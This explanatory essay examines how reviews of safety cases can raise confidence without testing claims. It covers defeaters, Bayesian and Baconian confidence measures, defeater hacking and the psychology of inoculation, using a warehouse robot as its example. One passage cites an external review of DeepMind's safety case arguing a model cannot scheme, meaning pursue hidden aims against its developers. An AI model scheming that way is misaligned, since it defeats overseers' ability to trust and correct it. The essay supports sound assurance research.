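# When challenging a safety case raises confidence without testing it

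## What is a ritual challenge to a safety claim?

A safety case, also called an assurance case, is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Companies write safety cases for aircraft, ships, railways, oil platforms and nuclear plants, and AI developers have recently begun to write them for their models. Rae, Provan, Aboelssaad and colleagues (2020) write in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* that practitioners and regulators in almost every safety-critical industry treat the safety case, or something equivalent, as the central confirmation that a technology is safe.

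The modern safety case dates from the 1970s, when safety engineers began to ask for an explicit argument showing how a system's design, together with the checks and tests performed on it, makes it safe. In the 1990s, according to *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), the argument took the form of a tree, with one broad claim at the top, narrower claims below it and evidence at the bottom. A claim is an assertion about a property of the system. A top claim such as "the system is adequately safe" is too vague for any test result to support or refute directly, so the author splits it into narrower claims until evidence can bear on each one. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) describe this method in a report for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory on autonomous systems.

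The author writes the safety case, the challenger attacks it, and the approver decides whether anyone may use the system. The challenger is there because someone who sets out to show that a system is safe will tend to read whatever turns up as a sign that it is. Bloomfield and Rushby call this confirmation bias a natural concern with safety cases, since writing one means building a case in the system's favour. They regard competent and diligent outside reviewers as a good defence, but such reviewers usually come in only now and then, and mostly towards the end, when changing the design is likely to be most expensive.

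A challenge is an organized attempt to find reasons why a claim, or the argument for it, may be wrong. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a thorough one. Google DeepMind had argued that a model could not scheme, that is, pursue hidden aims against its developers. Two outside reviewers each took one branch of that argument, examined the logic of every element in it, and then criticized each other's work. They produced a list of defeaters, which are recorded reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of reasoning.

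### A warehouse robot and two kinds of defeater

Suppose a company wants to run a wheeled robot in a warehouse where people work. The company claims that the robot stops before touching a person. Its evidence is 1,000 successful stops on a dry floor.

A challenger might find a log entry showing that the robot slid into a worker's leg last month. Logicians call this a rebutting defeater because it gives a reason to believe the claim's opposite. Or the challenger might point out that warehouse floors get wet and that nobody has tried the robot on a wet one. This is an undercutting defeater because it weakens the evidence for the claim without showing that the robot hits people. Bloomfield and colleagues use the same distinction and count insufficient test coverage among the typical sources of doubt. Undercutting defeaters are probably easier to overlook, because nothing has gone wrong yet.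 *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) gives a very similar example for small drones, in which someone calls a drone safe because its last 100 flights went well.

How much are the 1,000 stops worth? Bloomfield and Rushby insist that evidence has to do more than agree with a claim. It has to discriminate between the claim and its negation. One measure they discuss, which Kemeny and Oppenheim devised, compares *p*, the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, with *q*, the probability of seeing the same evidence if the claim is false:

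$$\frac{p - q}{p + q}$$

A value near 1 means strong evidence for the claim, a value near zero means weak evidence, and a negative value means evidence against it.

Suppose the worry is a faulty brake that fails once in a hundred stops on any floor. A robot with that fault would get through 1,000 stops without a failure only about once in 23,000 attempts, whereas a sound robot would nearly always manage it. The measure comes out very close to 1, and the tests are excellent evidence. Now suppose the worry is that the robot slides on wet floors. A robot with that fault passes dry-floor tests just as often as a robot without it. The two probabilities are equal, the measure is zero, and another 10,000 dry stops would leave it at zero. (Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against putting real numbers into such formulas. They think a rough judgment of low, medium or high already does most of the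 good.)

Once a challenger has raised a defeater, either closer analysis shows that it isn't one, or the author has to change the system or the safety case. The robot company could run tests on wet concrete, fit better tyres, or narrow the claim to dry floors and keep the robot out of the loading bay. Some doubt will always remain. Bloomfield and Rushby ask that people know about the remaining doubts, examine them, and consciously decide to accept them.

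### When a challenge becomes a ritual

The company's review might go like this. Five engineers from another department spend an afternoon reviewing the document. They ask how the author defines "touching", when someone last calibrated the distance sensor, and whether a diagram matches the text beside it. The author answers every question. The sign-off sheet reads "independently reviewed, all comments closed", and the site manager, who had been a little nervous, approves the robot. Nobody has mentioned wet floors. The reviewers have seen neither the robot nor the warehouse, and nothing in the review was likely to bring the subject up.

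This is a ritual challenge, meaning one that raises confidence although it had little chance of exposing a false claim. The manager came out surer than before, perhaps surer than if there had been no review, since hearing objections answered can harden a belief (psychologists study this as inoculation). And the review would have gone the same way if the robot were one that slides on wet concrete. A ritual challenge must have both features, because a weak review that everyone knows is weak wastes some time but misleads nobody, and a searching review that raises confidence is working as it should.

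A challenge's detection rate is the chance that it exposes a false claim, given that the claim is false. There is no sharp cutoff below which a challenge becomes a ritual, and it seems right to expect a higher rate from a review the approver relies on heavily than from one the approver treats as a formality.

A challenge can be a ritual whether or not the claim is true. If the robot does grip wet concrete well, the ritual does no harm this time, but the manager still had no better reason for confidence at five o'clock than at noon.

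Whether a challenge is a ritual does not depend on motive either, which separates ritual from fraud. Fraud requires somebody who knows that the claim is false or that the review is a sham, and hides it, whereas everybody involved in a ritual can be sincere. The five engineers may have read every page carefully and believed that they had tested the case.

An honest review can also miss a flaw without being a ritual. If the robot slides on one wet run in twenty, reviewers who hosed down the floor and ran it ten times would see the fault about 40 percent of the time. If all ten runs went well, the reviewers were unlucky, but much of their confidence would still be reasonable. If the robot does grip, even a hundred wet runs will produce no findings. A review that rightly finds little leaves the same short list of closed comments as a ritual does. To tell them apart, we need to know what the reviewers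 would have found if the claim had been false, and few review files record that.

### Probative blindness

*Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) uses the term "probative blindness" for cases where safety activities provide unwarranted assurance. ("Probative" is a legal term for evidence that tends to prove something.) The term covers safety activities in general, including hazard analyses, risk calculations and reviews. A ritual challenge is the form in which the activity is an attack on the safety argument. Rae and Alexander find probative blindness both in past accidents and in everyday safety work. They use historical examples to identify its characteristics and causes, with the aim of helping organizations assess what their current activities can prove.

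One likely cause is the use of features that make a review look weighty. In a companion paper, *Forecasts or fortune-telling* (2017), Rae and Alexander examine how safety analysts estimate the likelihood of specific events and when the judgments behind those estimates are valid. Analysts prefer experts to non-experts and several opinions to one, and they use special techniques to elicit and combine those opinions, all of which raises subjective confidence in the analysis. In the robot review, five engineers were more reassuring than one would have been, and a scoring sheet would have added to that reassurance, but a sixth engineer with the same document would have known no more about wet floors.

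People can also lose track of what an activity is for. Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, found that safety professionals often could not name an objective for their own tasks. They concentrated on administrative work, social work and demonstrating safety to others, and found it hard to do physical safety work within their organizations. Line managers' objectives took priority over the professionals' advice. Someone who cannot say what a review is supposed to find will have trouble noticing that the review was incapable of finding it.

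Distance from the real system seems to matter too. *When complicated governance meets complex reality* (2026), a case study of Britain's Ajax armoured vehicle, traces several failures in how the programme established what was true, including "decontextualised assurance" and the suppression of feedback. The dry test floor is a small example of assurance detached from the place where people will use the machine. Critics of safety cases have long called the result "paper safety", a phrase that became more widely used after a 2009 inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft.

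Very little evidence exists that could correct this kind of false confidence. Rae and colleagues describe twenty years of academic discussion in which researchers elaborated on safety cases at length but almost never evaluated them. They found little or no work on whether safety cases lead to safer systems, and they cite a 2016 cross-industry review that identified such research as still needed. The same lack of research means that nobody has shown safety cases to be empty. Andrew Rae is also an author of most of the studies just described, so their agreement counts for less than agreement among independent researchers would. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on the foundations of safety cases for the most capable AI models, does cite the work on probative blindness, so the idea has spread beyond its original field.

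### Where the word "ritual" comes from

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that many organizations survive by having the structures society expects, largely regardless of how well those structures work. Schools and hospitals were among their main examples. An organization's standing depends more on whether a sick worker sees a doctor who follows accepted procedures than on whether the treatment helps.

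Inspection is dangerous for an organization like that because it can uncover failures and violates the assumption that everyone is competent and acts in good faith. Meyer and Rowan argued that such organizations therefore keep inspection to a minimum and make the rest ceremonial. Outsiders, including accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government bodies, cooperate by accepting credentials at face value because that is easier and more stable than checking.

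Meyer and Rowan expected this where outsiders find results hard to judge. Nobody can inspect a school leaver's education the way a buyer can inspect a car. Safety claims about rare accidents are especially hard to judge by results. A robot that will injure someone once in ten years looks, for most of those years, exactly like one that never will. With so little feedback, a panel's review of the safety case can become a credential that people value for its own sake. That last step extends the 1977 argument, which was theoretical and partly a set of hypotheses for others to test.

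Michael Power, an accounting scholar, extended the theme to auditing in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1999). The book describes the rapid growth of auditing in Britain and North America since the early 1980s, as it spread from finance to medicine, the environment, teaching and many other areas. Power attributes this growth to political demands for accountability and control, and argues that people's expectations of audits fit poorly with what audits can do.

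In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), Power discusses three criticisms of the thesis: that the book relied too heavily on Britain, that it sampled on the dependent variable, and that it offered no mechanism by which the effects of auditing persist and change. Power's answer is a later model of how the audit trail itself shapes an organization. Sampling on the dependent variable means picking cases because they already show the effect, and the criticism applies equally to evidence about ritual challenges. Inquiries examine the reviews that came before disasters, but seldom the reviews that caught a fault. Accident reports can therefore show that ritual challenges happen, and how, but they are a poor guide to how often.

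Ben Hutchinson's research is closer to safety reviews than Power's. He studied health and safety audits and found that they were ineffective at picking up the weak signals that warn of disaster, and so worked more as a source of comfort. This account of the finding comes from Peter Bateman's short summary on the forum of *Safeguard* magazine, and it is unclear from that summary how Hutchinson measured what the audits had missed.

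### Whether a ritual can do useful work

Meyer and Rowan saw some value in ceremony. They held that the confidence it generates is "in no way fraudulent", and that people who have publicly committed themselves to an organization's standards often work behind the scenes to make things work. They took no position on whether the arrangement does good or harm overall. Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, similarly argue that the activities organizations carry out in the name of safety are primarily a performance. They say these activities may help to prevent injuries, but that this is only part of their purpose.

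An author who knows that five engineers will read the robot's safety case on Thursday may reread it on Wednesday, notice that every test took place on a dry floor, and order a test on a wet floor. The review has then made the warehouse safer without finding anything. The meeting may also bring the site manager together with the people who built the robot, perhaps for the only time. These benefits are plausible, but they also lack the evaluation that Rae and colleagues say is missing.

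Benefits such as better preparation are reasons to hold reviews, but they give little reason to trust the outcome. If preparation led to a wet-floor test, the test is the reason for greater confidence, and the approver can ask to see its results. The lack of serious objections from the engineers at Thursday's review adds almost nothing. Preparation also depends on the author expecting awkward questions, and an author who has sat through ten reviews without one has little reason to prepare for the eleventh.

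## How much should surviving a challenge raise confidence?

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, gives an exact answer from three numbers. The first, *p*, is the chance before the review that the claim is true. The second, the detection rate *d*, is the chance that the challenge reveals that the claim is false, if it is. The third, *f*, is the chance that the challenge leads reviewers to reject the claim if it is true, for example because they mistake sound reasoning for an error.

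A claim can survive because it is true and the reviewers leave it standing, which has probability *p*(1 − *f*). It can also survive because it is false and the reviewers miss the fault, which has probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). The chance that a surviving claim is true is the first probability divided by the sum of the two:

$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{survived}) = \frac{p(1-f)}{p(1-f) + (1-p)(1-d)}$$

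Suppose 900 of 1,000 safety claims are true, and a review rejects 80 percent of the false claims and 10 percent of the true ones. The surviving claims are 810 true ones and 20 false ones. An approver who relies on a surviving claim will be wrong 20 times in 830, or about 2.4 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent before the review.

Now let the review expose only 10 percent of false claims. The survivors are 810 true claims and 90 false ones, and 810 out of 900 is 0.9, exactly where the approver started. The reviewers have rejected a tenth of everything without regard to whether it was true. Whenever *d* equals *f*, survival says nothing about the claim. (If *d* is lower than *f*, survival is mildly bad news. Reviewers who object to anything unfamiliar and wave through anything that resembles the last approved design might manage this.)

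The trouble is that both reviews can produce the same sign-off sheet. An approver who assumes a detection rate of 0.8 when the real one is 0.1 sees a 2.4 percent chance of error where the chance is 10 percent. That is what a ritual challenge does, put into figures. With *p* at 0.9 and *f* at 0.1 throughout, other detection rates give these results:

| Detection rate | Chance that a surviving claim is true | Remaining chance of error |
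|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.900 | 10.0% |
| 0.30 | 0.920 | 8.0% |
| 0.50 | 0.942 | 5.8% |
| 0.80 | 0.976 | 2.4% |
| 0.95 | 0.994 | 0.6% |

A review that catches half of all false claims sounds respectable, yet it leaves more than half of the original risk in place.

The calculation is shorter in odds. Surviving multiplies the odds that the claim is true by (1 − *f*)/(1 − *d*). For the good review this factor is 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, so odds of 9 to 1 become 40.5 to 1. For the poor review the factor is 1, so the review added nothing, even though a claim at 0.9 still sounds well supported. The ratio compares the same two chances as the measure for the robot's dry-floor stops, and Bloomfield and Rushby trace such ratios to the wartime codebreaking of Alan Turing and I. J. Good. They give the example of a test oracle, which engineers use to judge whether a test came out right. Extensive validation of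 the oracle against the previous version of a system is no evidence of how it handles requirements that have changed since.

By the formula, an absence of objections is evidence for a safety case to the extent that a flawed case would have drawn objections. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* lists "arguing from ignorance" among the fallacies found in safety arguments, with the example of someone who calls a drone battery healthy because it has never had a fault. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely a bad battery would have been to show a fault, so a hundred long flights in the cold might tell us a good deal about the battery, and two short flights in mild weather very little.

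Approvers seldom know the detection rate. Someone who thinks it equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.1 should use the average, 0.45, which gives a 6.4 percent chance of error. That is much closer to the pessimistic answer than a reader would expect from a sign-off sheet, and it seems to me the right figure for most reviews that nobody has tested.

### Several reviews with one blind spot

People who doubt one review often hold another. If three reviews each have a detection rate of 0.8 and miss false claims independently, the 100 false claims shrink to 20, then to 4, then to 0.8. The true claims also shrink, from 900 to about 656, because each review wrongly rejects a tenth of those that remain. About 0.12 percent of the surviving claims are then false, or one in 820.

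Suppose instead that the 20 false claims that got through the first review all contain a kind of fault that no reviewer thinks to look for. The second and third panels then miss the same 20. If the panels also make the same mistaken objections, and so reject the same 90 true claims, 810 true and 20 false claims remain after all three reviews. The chance that a surviving claim is false is still 2.4 percent, about twenty times what the approver would calculate by treating the reviews as independent. Checking the panels one at a time would not reveal the problem, because each has a detection rate of 0.8.

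For a second review, *d* has to be the chance of exposing a false claim *that has already survived the first review*, and *f* needs the same adjustment. In the warehouse robot example, suppose that the site manager's 10 percent doubt consists of 7 points for sliding on wet floors and 3 points for a faulty brake. A brake specialist who catches 80 percent of brake faults and no wet-floor faults would detect 24 percent of unsafe robots overall. Out of 1,000 such robots, 76 unsafe ones would get past the specialist, including 70 that slide on wet floors. A second brake specialist who works independently and is just as good would catch about 5 of those 76, or roughly 6 percent. If this specialist also wrongly objects to 10 percent of the sound robots, passing the second review should not raise confidence.

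A reviewer with different blind spots would help. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, address a closely related question: how to combine confidence in the separate parts of a safety argument. They used to multiply the probabilities of the subclaims if they were independent, and add up the doubts if they were correlated. With twenty subclaims at 95 percent each, multiplying gives about 36 percent confidence in the whole argument, and adding the doubts gives zero. They no longer recommend either calculation for general use, because both produce very low figures and largely ignore how the argument works. They now consider why an argument has several parts. Testing a program and analysing its code without running it can each remove concerns about the same claim that the other would leave, in which case the two together justify more confidence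 than either alone. Two similar test campaigns would mostly remove the same concerns.

### Counting resolved doubts

Detection rates are hard to obtain, so reviewers may instead count resolved objections, which the review file does contain. Eliminative argumentation builds confidence in a claim by listing reasons it might be false, called defeaters, and removing them one at a time. Its best-known measure comes from *Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2013). If an author has identified *y* defeaters and resolved *x* of them, the claim has a "Baconian probability" of *x*|*y*, read as "*x* out of *y*". The name refers to Francis Bacon, who in 1620 objected to drawing conclusions from a mere list of favourable instances.

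Their example is the claim that the key markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. The evidence is an expert design review that found no ambiguities and usage logs that show no user errors. There are six doubts about this evidence. The experts may have reviewed an old design, or reviewed it badly. The logs may be inaccurate, the trials may have been too few, the participants may not have been typical users, and the conditions may not have been typical. The case resolves the first four doubts and leaves the last two open, so the score is 4|6.

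Those last two defeaters are serious, because we can learn little from logs from a quiet office about how a tired nurse would use the keypad in a dim ward. Now suppose that someone adds ten trivial defeaters to the list and resolves them all. *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation* (Graydon, 2016), a NASA technical memorandum, gives an example of a trivial defeater, which is that random bit flips in the computer's memory might have corrupted the test report while somebody was typing it. Nobody can rule this out, but it isn't worth worrying about. Resolving ten such defeaters raises the score from 4|6 to 14|16, but the two serious defeaters remain unresolved and nobody knows any more about the keypad than before.

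The score's inventors say plainly that 4|6 is not a fraction and that the measure has "little or nothing to do with" the ordinary probability that a claim is true. They also say that the second number "is not so interesting" and that readers should look at the residual doubt, meaning the defeaters still open. Read that way, the padding achieves nothing, because two defeaters are open both before and after it. In other work that Graydon quotes, the same team shows that one claim with one body of evidence can score either 1|2 or 3|4, depending on how finely the analyst divides up the gaps in a software test, and warns against comparing scores directly.

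On the other hand, Goodenough and colleagues also describe confidence as "just a function of" how many reasons for doubt, or defeaters, people have identified and removed, which readers could take as an invitation to count. They recognized that defeaters differ in importance but thought it wasn't essential for the score to reflect this. According to Graydon, they reasoned that a developer would not claim extra confidence for removing low-impact defeaters, just as no developer pads a safety case with harmless and wildly improbable hazards. That assumption is reasonable for a careful engineer working alone, but much less safe when a client, a manager or a regulator will look at the total.

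Graydon's main criticism is that the engineering version of the score leaves out an important part of the original idea. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who first gave Baconian probability a precise form, had in mind a fixed series of tests for one class of hypotheses, ranked by how likely each was to prove a hypothesis wrong. Each test repeated all the conditions of the earlier ones and added a new one, so a hypothesis that passed the fourth test always had more support than one that had passed only the third. Repeating a test, such as holding the same review three times, could expose an earlier error, but no number of repetitions could lift a hypothesis to the next rank. Cohen considered but rejected simply counting the tests a hypothesis had passed, partly because some tests are far more searching than others.

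Without the ranking, a higher score can go with weaker support. The risk grows when people do arithmetic on the scores. Graydon describes a proposal by Duan and colleagues that feeds the numbers of resolved and open doubts into a beta distribution, a curve that represents uncertainty about a proportion. For the keypad, resolving ten trivial doubts would raise the curve's average from about 0.67 to about 0.88. Graydon allowed that an imperfect count might still be useful, since doubts may usually be similar enough in importance. But no one had tested that, and he recommended renaming the count and telling readers that its validity was unproven.

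### Does a resolved defeater earn extra confidence?

A disagreement about how much an answered objection should raise confidence underlies the counting. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) describe two positions in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* In the view they call deductive, resolving an objection, or defeater, returns the argument to a neutral state. The defeasible view holds that the argument has passed a test and deserves more confidence than if nobody had objected.

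Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's framework for safety cases, leans towards the first view. If the author deals with every doubt about a claim, the initial confidence in it usually "remains the same". *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the framework to the most capable AI models. A refuted defeater drops out of the assessment, and the top claim has no support until the team has either dismissed each potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. Eliminative argumentation takes the second view. In *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation*, Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues (2023) describe confidence that rises or falls in steps as evidence of different weight comes in. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, call eliminative argumentation "a contrary approach" to their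 own. However, Bloomfield and Rushby also wrote in 2020 that confidence should reflect the number and severity of the defeaters considered and eliminated, which is closer to the second view.

The formula can test both views. Suppose a site manager who has never thought about wet floors puts the chance that the robot is safe at 0.9 because of other worries. An engineer points out that one in twenty robots of this type slides on wet concrete, regardless of any other faults. The manager's figure should drop to 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.855. The company then runs a wet-floor test that every sliding robot would fail and every gripping robot would pass. The robot passes, so resolving the defeater returns this manager's confidence to exactly 0.9, but no higher.

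A second manager has managed warehouses before and had wet floors in mind from the start. This manager's initial confidence, *p*, is 0.855. In the formula, *f* is 0 and *d* is about 0.34, because sliders make up about a third of the ways the claim could be false. Resolving the defeater through the test therefore justifies raising this manager's confidence to 0.9, a gain of four and a half points.

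Given the same evidence, both managers end up equally confident. I think most of the dispute is about whether the starting figure already allowed for the doubt. An approver who had allowed for it should become more confident when it is removed, while one who had not should first lose confidence and then recover it. Bayes' rule does not determine how far confidence should fall when someone raises a possibility missing from the calculation, so the 5 percent in this example had to come from outside the rule.

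Both views can also be too generous. Suppose there is no wet-floor test. The author replies that the tyres meet the industry standard, and the reviewers accept the reply and close the comment. If sliding robots are just as likely as gripping ones to have standard tyres, the reply is no evidence of grip, and both managers should stay at 0.855. The first manager should therefore finish the review less confident than at the start. Under a rule that every resolved defeater restores the argument, that manager would return to 0.9, and under a rule that awards credit, the manager would end up higher still. If the company does run a wet-floor test, but the test catches only four sliders out of five, a pass should raise confidence to about 0.891, slightly below 0.9.

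The search for problems can also raise confidence, apart from how well the engineers answer any objection it turns up. If they searched the whole design for a week and found only the problem with wet floors, that is some evidence against the manager's other worries. How strong it is depends on whether the search would have found those other problems if they existed. However, an objection that forces a real repair may suggest that the author was careless elsewhere. In that case, even a well-resolved defeater is a reason to examine the rest more closely.

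The stricter view has a practical advantage, mostly unrelated to probability, because it gives people no reason to invent trivial objections. Under this view, answering them only restores the argument to where it stood, and two serious open doubts about a keypad still block the top claim. The view is weakest where it allows a doubt to be accepted as residual. Bloomfield and Rushby say in their 2025 report that the author must have shown that such doubts pose negligible risk, so much depends on who judges that.

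### Numbers for a whole safety case

Several research groups have tried to calculate a single figure for confidence in an entire argument. Graydon and Holloway examined twelve such methods in a 2016 NASA report, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. The journal *Safety Science* published a revised version in 2017. Five of the methods used Bayesian belief networks, which link uncertain statements so that a change in one alters the probability of others. Six used theories of evidence that separate disbelief from ignorance, and one used a weighted average.

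Graydon and Holloway first tried to reproduce the worked examples in the original papers, to make sure that they had understood each method. They succeeded for ten of the twelve. Then they looked for a case in which the method would give an implausible answer, where possible by altering the proposers' own example and keeping the same rules and weights, so that nobody could blame the result on misuse. They found counterexamples for nine, including the beta-distribution method of Duan and colleagues. (Bloomfield and Rushby later wrote that all of the methods could deliver implausible results, which goes somewhat beyond what the study found.)

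A counterexample shows that a method can fail, but not how often. Perhaps more damaging, only two of the twelve proposals came with any empirical assessment. The proposers had usually shown one illustrative argument for which the calculation gave a sensible answer, and Graydon and Holloway point out that this cannot establish that the next answer will be sensible. They wanted controlled experiments or historical studies before anyone used such a figure to help decide whether a critical system should enter service. They also worried that the appearance of computational rigour would lead decision-makers to trust a bad number.

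Bloomfield and Rushby say that their 2025 method avoids these counterexamples. That is useful, but it falls well short of the validation that Graydon and Holloway asked for. Bloomfield and Rushby defend using numbers by arguing that words can be misunderstood. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, and the confusion contributed to the failure. Bloomfield and Rushby also warn that numbers can mislead, citing the *Challenger* disaster, where managers relied on risk figures that were far too low while engineers had serious worries that they had not expressed as numbers. In Assurance 2.0, the calculation comes last, after people have checked the logic and searched for defeaters.

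Graydon and Holloway's criticism also applies to the 0.9 and the 0.8 at the start of this section. Bayes' rule is a theorem, but those inputs are invented, and a safety case that reported "97.6 percent" based on such guesses would deserve the same criticism. The formula is useful for comparisons because it shows that the resulting confidence depends heavily on the detection rate for any reasonable starting figure.

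### Defeater hacking

If a score or tally influences approvers, people have a reason to improve it. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a standard form for recording defeaters, warns of "defeater hacking", which means leaving out, misclassifying or selectively including defeaters to make a safety case look robust. Practitioners may concentrate on low-impact issues and overlook systemic ones, until the analysis becomes an exercise in compliance. A clear example would be a safety case that resolves ten defeaters about bit flips but leaves two questions about real users open.

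Gohar and colleagues accept that their form does not remove the risk. They suggest formal criteria for when a list of defeaters is complete, automatic searches of logs and failure histories for doubts nobody has raised, and third-party assessment. Their warning is plausible, but they do not report how often hacking happens or describe anyone caught doing it. They cite Graydon and Holloway for the illusion of robustness, but that study tested methods of calculation and did not investigate whether people were gaming them.

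A list of doubts can be padded without anyone intending to deceive. Graydon notes that two honest analysts can divide the same doubts into lists of different lengths. Trivial defeaters are also easier to think of than serious ones, and much easier to resolve. A conscientious team with a month left before approval could close fourteen of sixteen doubts by starting with the ones it knew how to answer.

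## Why does rebutting objections make people surer?

A list of fourteen closed doubts can reassure an approver even when the answers contain almost no evidence. Psychologists have studied a simpler version of this since 1961. They give people an argument against something they believe, let them read or write a rebuttal, and measure how the belief has changed. In some experiments the belief becomes harder to shift, and in others people feel more certain of it. An approver could show either effect without the other.

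### Inoculation

William McGuire, an American social psychologist, thought that people mostly avoid arguments against their own beliefs, so they stay confident but get no practice in defending those beliefs. He proposed that a weakened attack, together with a rebuttal, would prepare them for a stronger attack later, as a vaccine prepares the body for an infection. This became known as inoculation theory.

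To test it, McGuire needed beliefs that people had rarely heard questioned, so he chose ones such as the belief that it is good to brush one's teeth after every meal. In the first experiment, which McGuire and Papageorgis published in 1961, students read objections and rebuttals for some of these beliefs, and only supporting arguments for others. A few days later they read strong attacks on the beliefs. Their beliefs weakened least where they had already read objections and rebuttals.

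*The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (McGuire, 1961) reported a follow-up that bears more directly on reviews, because some of the strong attacks used objections that the students had already seen refuted and others used new ones. The 168 University of Illinois students thought they were helping to develop a test of analytic ability. On the belief that everyone should see a doctor once a year, for example, a student might read the objection that check-ups would swamp medical services, then a detailed explanation of why they would not. At the end of the session, students rated their agreement with each belief from 1 to 15.

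| What the students read | Average belief afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.44 |
| A strong attack only | 9.94 |
| Supporting arguments, then an attack | 10.54 |
| Rebutted objections, then an attack using the same objections | 12.16 |
| Rebutted objections, then an attack using new objections | 9.96 |
| Supporting arguments and rebutted objections, then an attack using new objections | 11.25 |

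Rebuttals alone protected students almost completely against the objections they dealt with, but not at all against new ones. Even new objections had only about half their usual effect on students who had also read supporting arguments.

A reviewed safety case contains both kinds of material, many pages of supporting evidence and a log of answered objections. If McGuire's result applies here, an approver who has read both will be harder to persuade with an objection that nobody raised in the review, such as one about wet floors. But beliefs about tooth-brushing are very different from judgments about warehouse robots, and this particular comparison comes from one experiment.

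In 2010 Banas and Rains published a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, that covered 54 tests of inoculation. Inoculation protected people's beliefs better than supporting arguments or no preparation, and it worked about equally well against objections they had already seen rebutted and new ones. This makes ritual challenges more worrying than McGuire's result did, because answering trivial comments might make an approver less open to serious ones. The effects were modest, at roughly 0.4 of a standard deviation compared with no preparation and 0.2 compared with supporting arguments.

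The meta-analysis had to leave out McGuire's experiments because too few of their statistics were published. Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023), in *Sixty Years Later*, therefore repeated the first experiment, registering their methods and analysis in advance. The final sample was 679 students from three Dutch universities, and the study used two beliefs, about the benefits of antibiotics and the importance of investing in education. Two to seven days after the preparation, everyone read a strong attack on both beliefs. Belief fell by 1.40 points among inoculated students, 2.40 among those who had read supporting arguments, and 2.22 among those who had read nothing.

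On the whole, the replication succeeded, but the benefit looks smaller in the final scores. Inoculated students ended at 11.51 and unprepared students at 10.91 on a 15-point scale. The gap is only 0.6 partly because the inoculated students had started slightly lower. For antibiotics alone, inoculation had no statistically significant advantage over no preparation.

Neither experiment shows that rebuttals make people surer straight away. In McGuire's study, students who had read only rebutted objections averaged 11.30 before facing a strong attack, below the 12.44 of those who had read nothing. Students who had read only supporting arguments averaged 13.48. Fransen and colleagues found a similar but weaker pattern. McGuire noted that these beliefs began so near the top of the scale that they had little room to rise, which may partly explain the results.

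An approver might therefore report no more confidence after a review than before it, but be slower to listen when a technician mentions wet floors a month later. Asking approvers how confident they are before and after the review would not detect that change.

### Certainty after resisting an argument

Zakary Tormala and Richard Petty studied certainty in experiments published in 2002. They asked what people conclude about a belief after noticing that an argument has failed to change it. *Resisting Persuasion and Attitude Certainty* (Tormala and Petty, 2004) describes these experiments and several that followed.

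The researchers told undergraduates that their university might require everyone to pass a comprehensive exam before graduating, an idea most students dislike. Two groups read the same message, which said the exam would lead to better grades and higher starting salaries, and then listed counterarguments. One group believed that these were the university's strongest arguments, while the other believed that they were weak and that the researchers wanted reactions to all kinds of arguments. A control group heard about the exam, read an unrelated article and listed no counterarguments.

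Opinions of the exam were about the same in all three groups, so the message had persuaded hardly anyone, but certainty differed. It averaged 5.10 in the control group, 6.16 among students who thought they had resisted strong arguments, and 4.33 among those who thought the arguments were weak, though this last figure is not reliably different from the control group's. In a second experiment, the averages for the same groups were 4.83, 5.39 and 4.78. Students who thought they had resisted strong arguments were more certain than the control group by a little more than half a standard deviation in the first experiment and a little less than 0.4 standard deviations in the second.

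The extra certainty seems to have had practical effects. In the second experiment, students' opinions predicted their voting intentions on the exam more closely if they believed they had resisted strong arguments, with a correlation of 0.89 against 0.72 for the "weak" group and 0.68 for the control group. In another experiment, students read a second message about 15 minutes later, with new arguments for the exam. Those who had resisted the supposedly strong first message barely changed their opinions, while the "weak" group changed theirs about as much as the control group did.

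People also had to notice that they had resisted the message before they became more certain. When Tormala and Petty led students to think that the message had swayed them, their certainty did not increase. Students who thought the message was strong did not produce more or better counterarguments, but they believed that they had argued more successfully. Tormala and Petty's explanation is that people who see an argument fail to change their mind infer that they were probably right, but discount that inference if the argument was too weak to have changed anyone's mind.

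That inference is sensible. Under the confidence formula, surviving a searching attack should also count for more than surviving a weak one. But the students learned how searching the attack was from a label, and they were almost certain to resist it. They opposed the exam, the researchers asked them for counterarguments, and they did not need good ones to keep their opinion. A student with poor reasons for opposing the exam could have kept that opinion as easily as a student with excellent ones.

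In a safety review, the author is most like these students, because the author has a position to defend and writes the replies. The approver is more like McGuire's students, who read rebuttals that somebody else has written. The review may therefore make the author surer and the approver's view harder to change. An approver who already wants the project to go ahead may privately do some of the author's arguing too, and so show both effects.

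### Poor replies, failed attacks and changes of subject

Resisting an argument can also lower certainty. In a later experiment, Tormala and Petty measured students' certainty about the exam, had them argue against the same message, and then pretended that a computer was comparing their counterarguments with other students'. Students who were told that their counterarguments were weak didn't change their minds about the exam, but they became less certain. Among those told that their counterarguments were strong, certainty stayed at about 7 on a 9-point scale.

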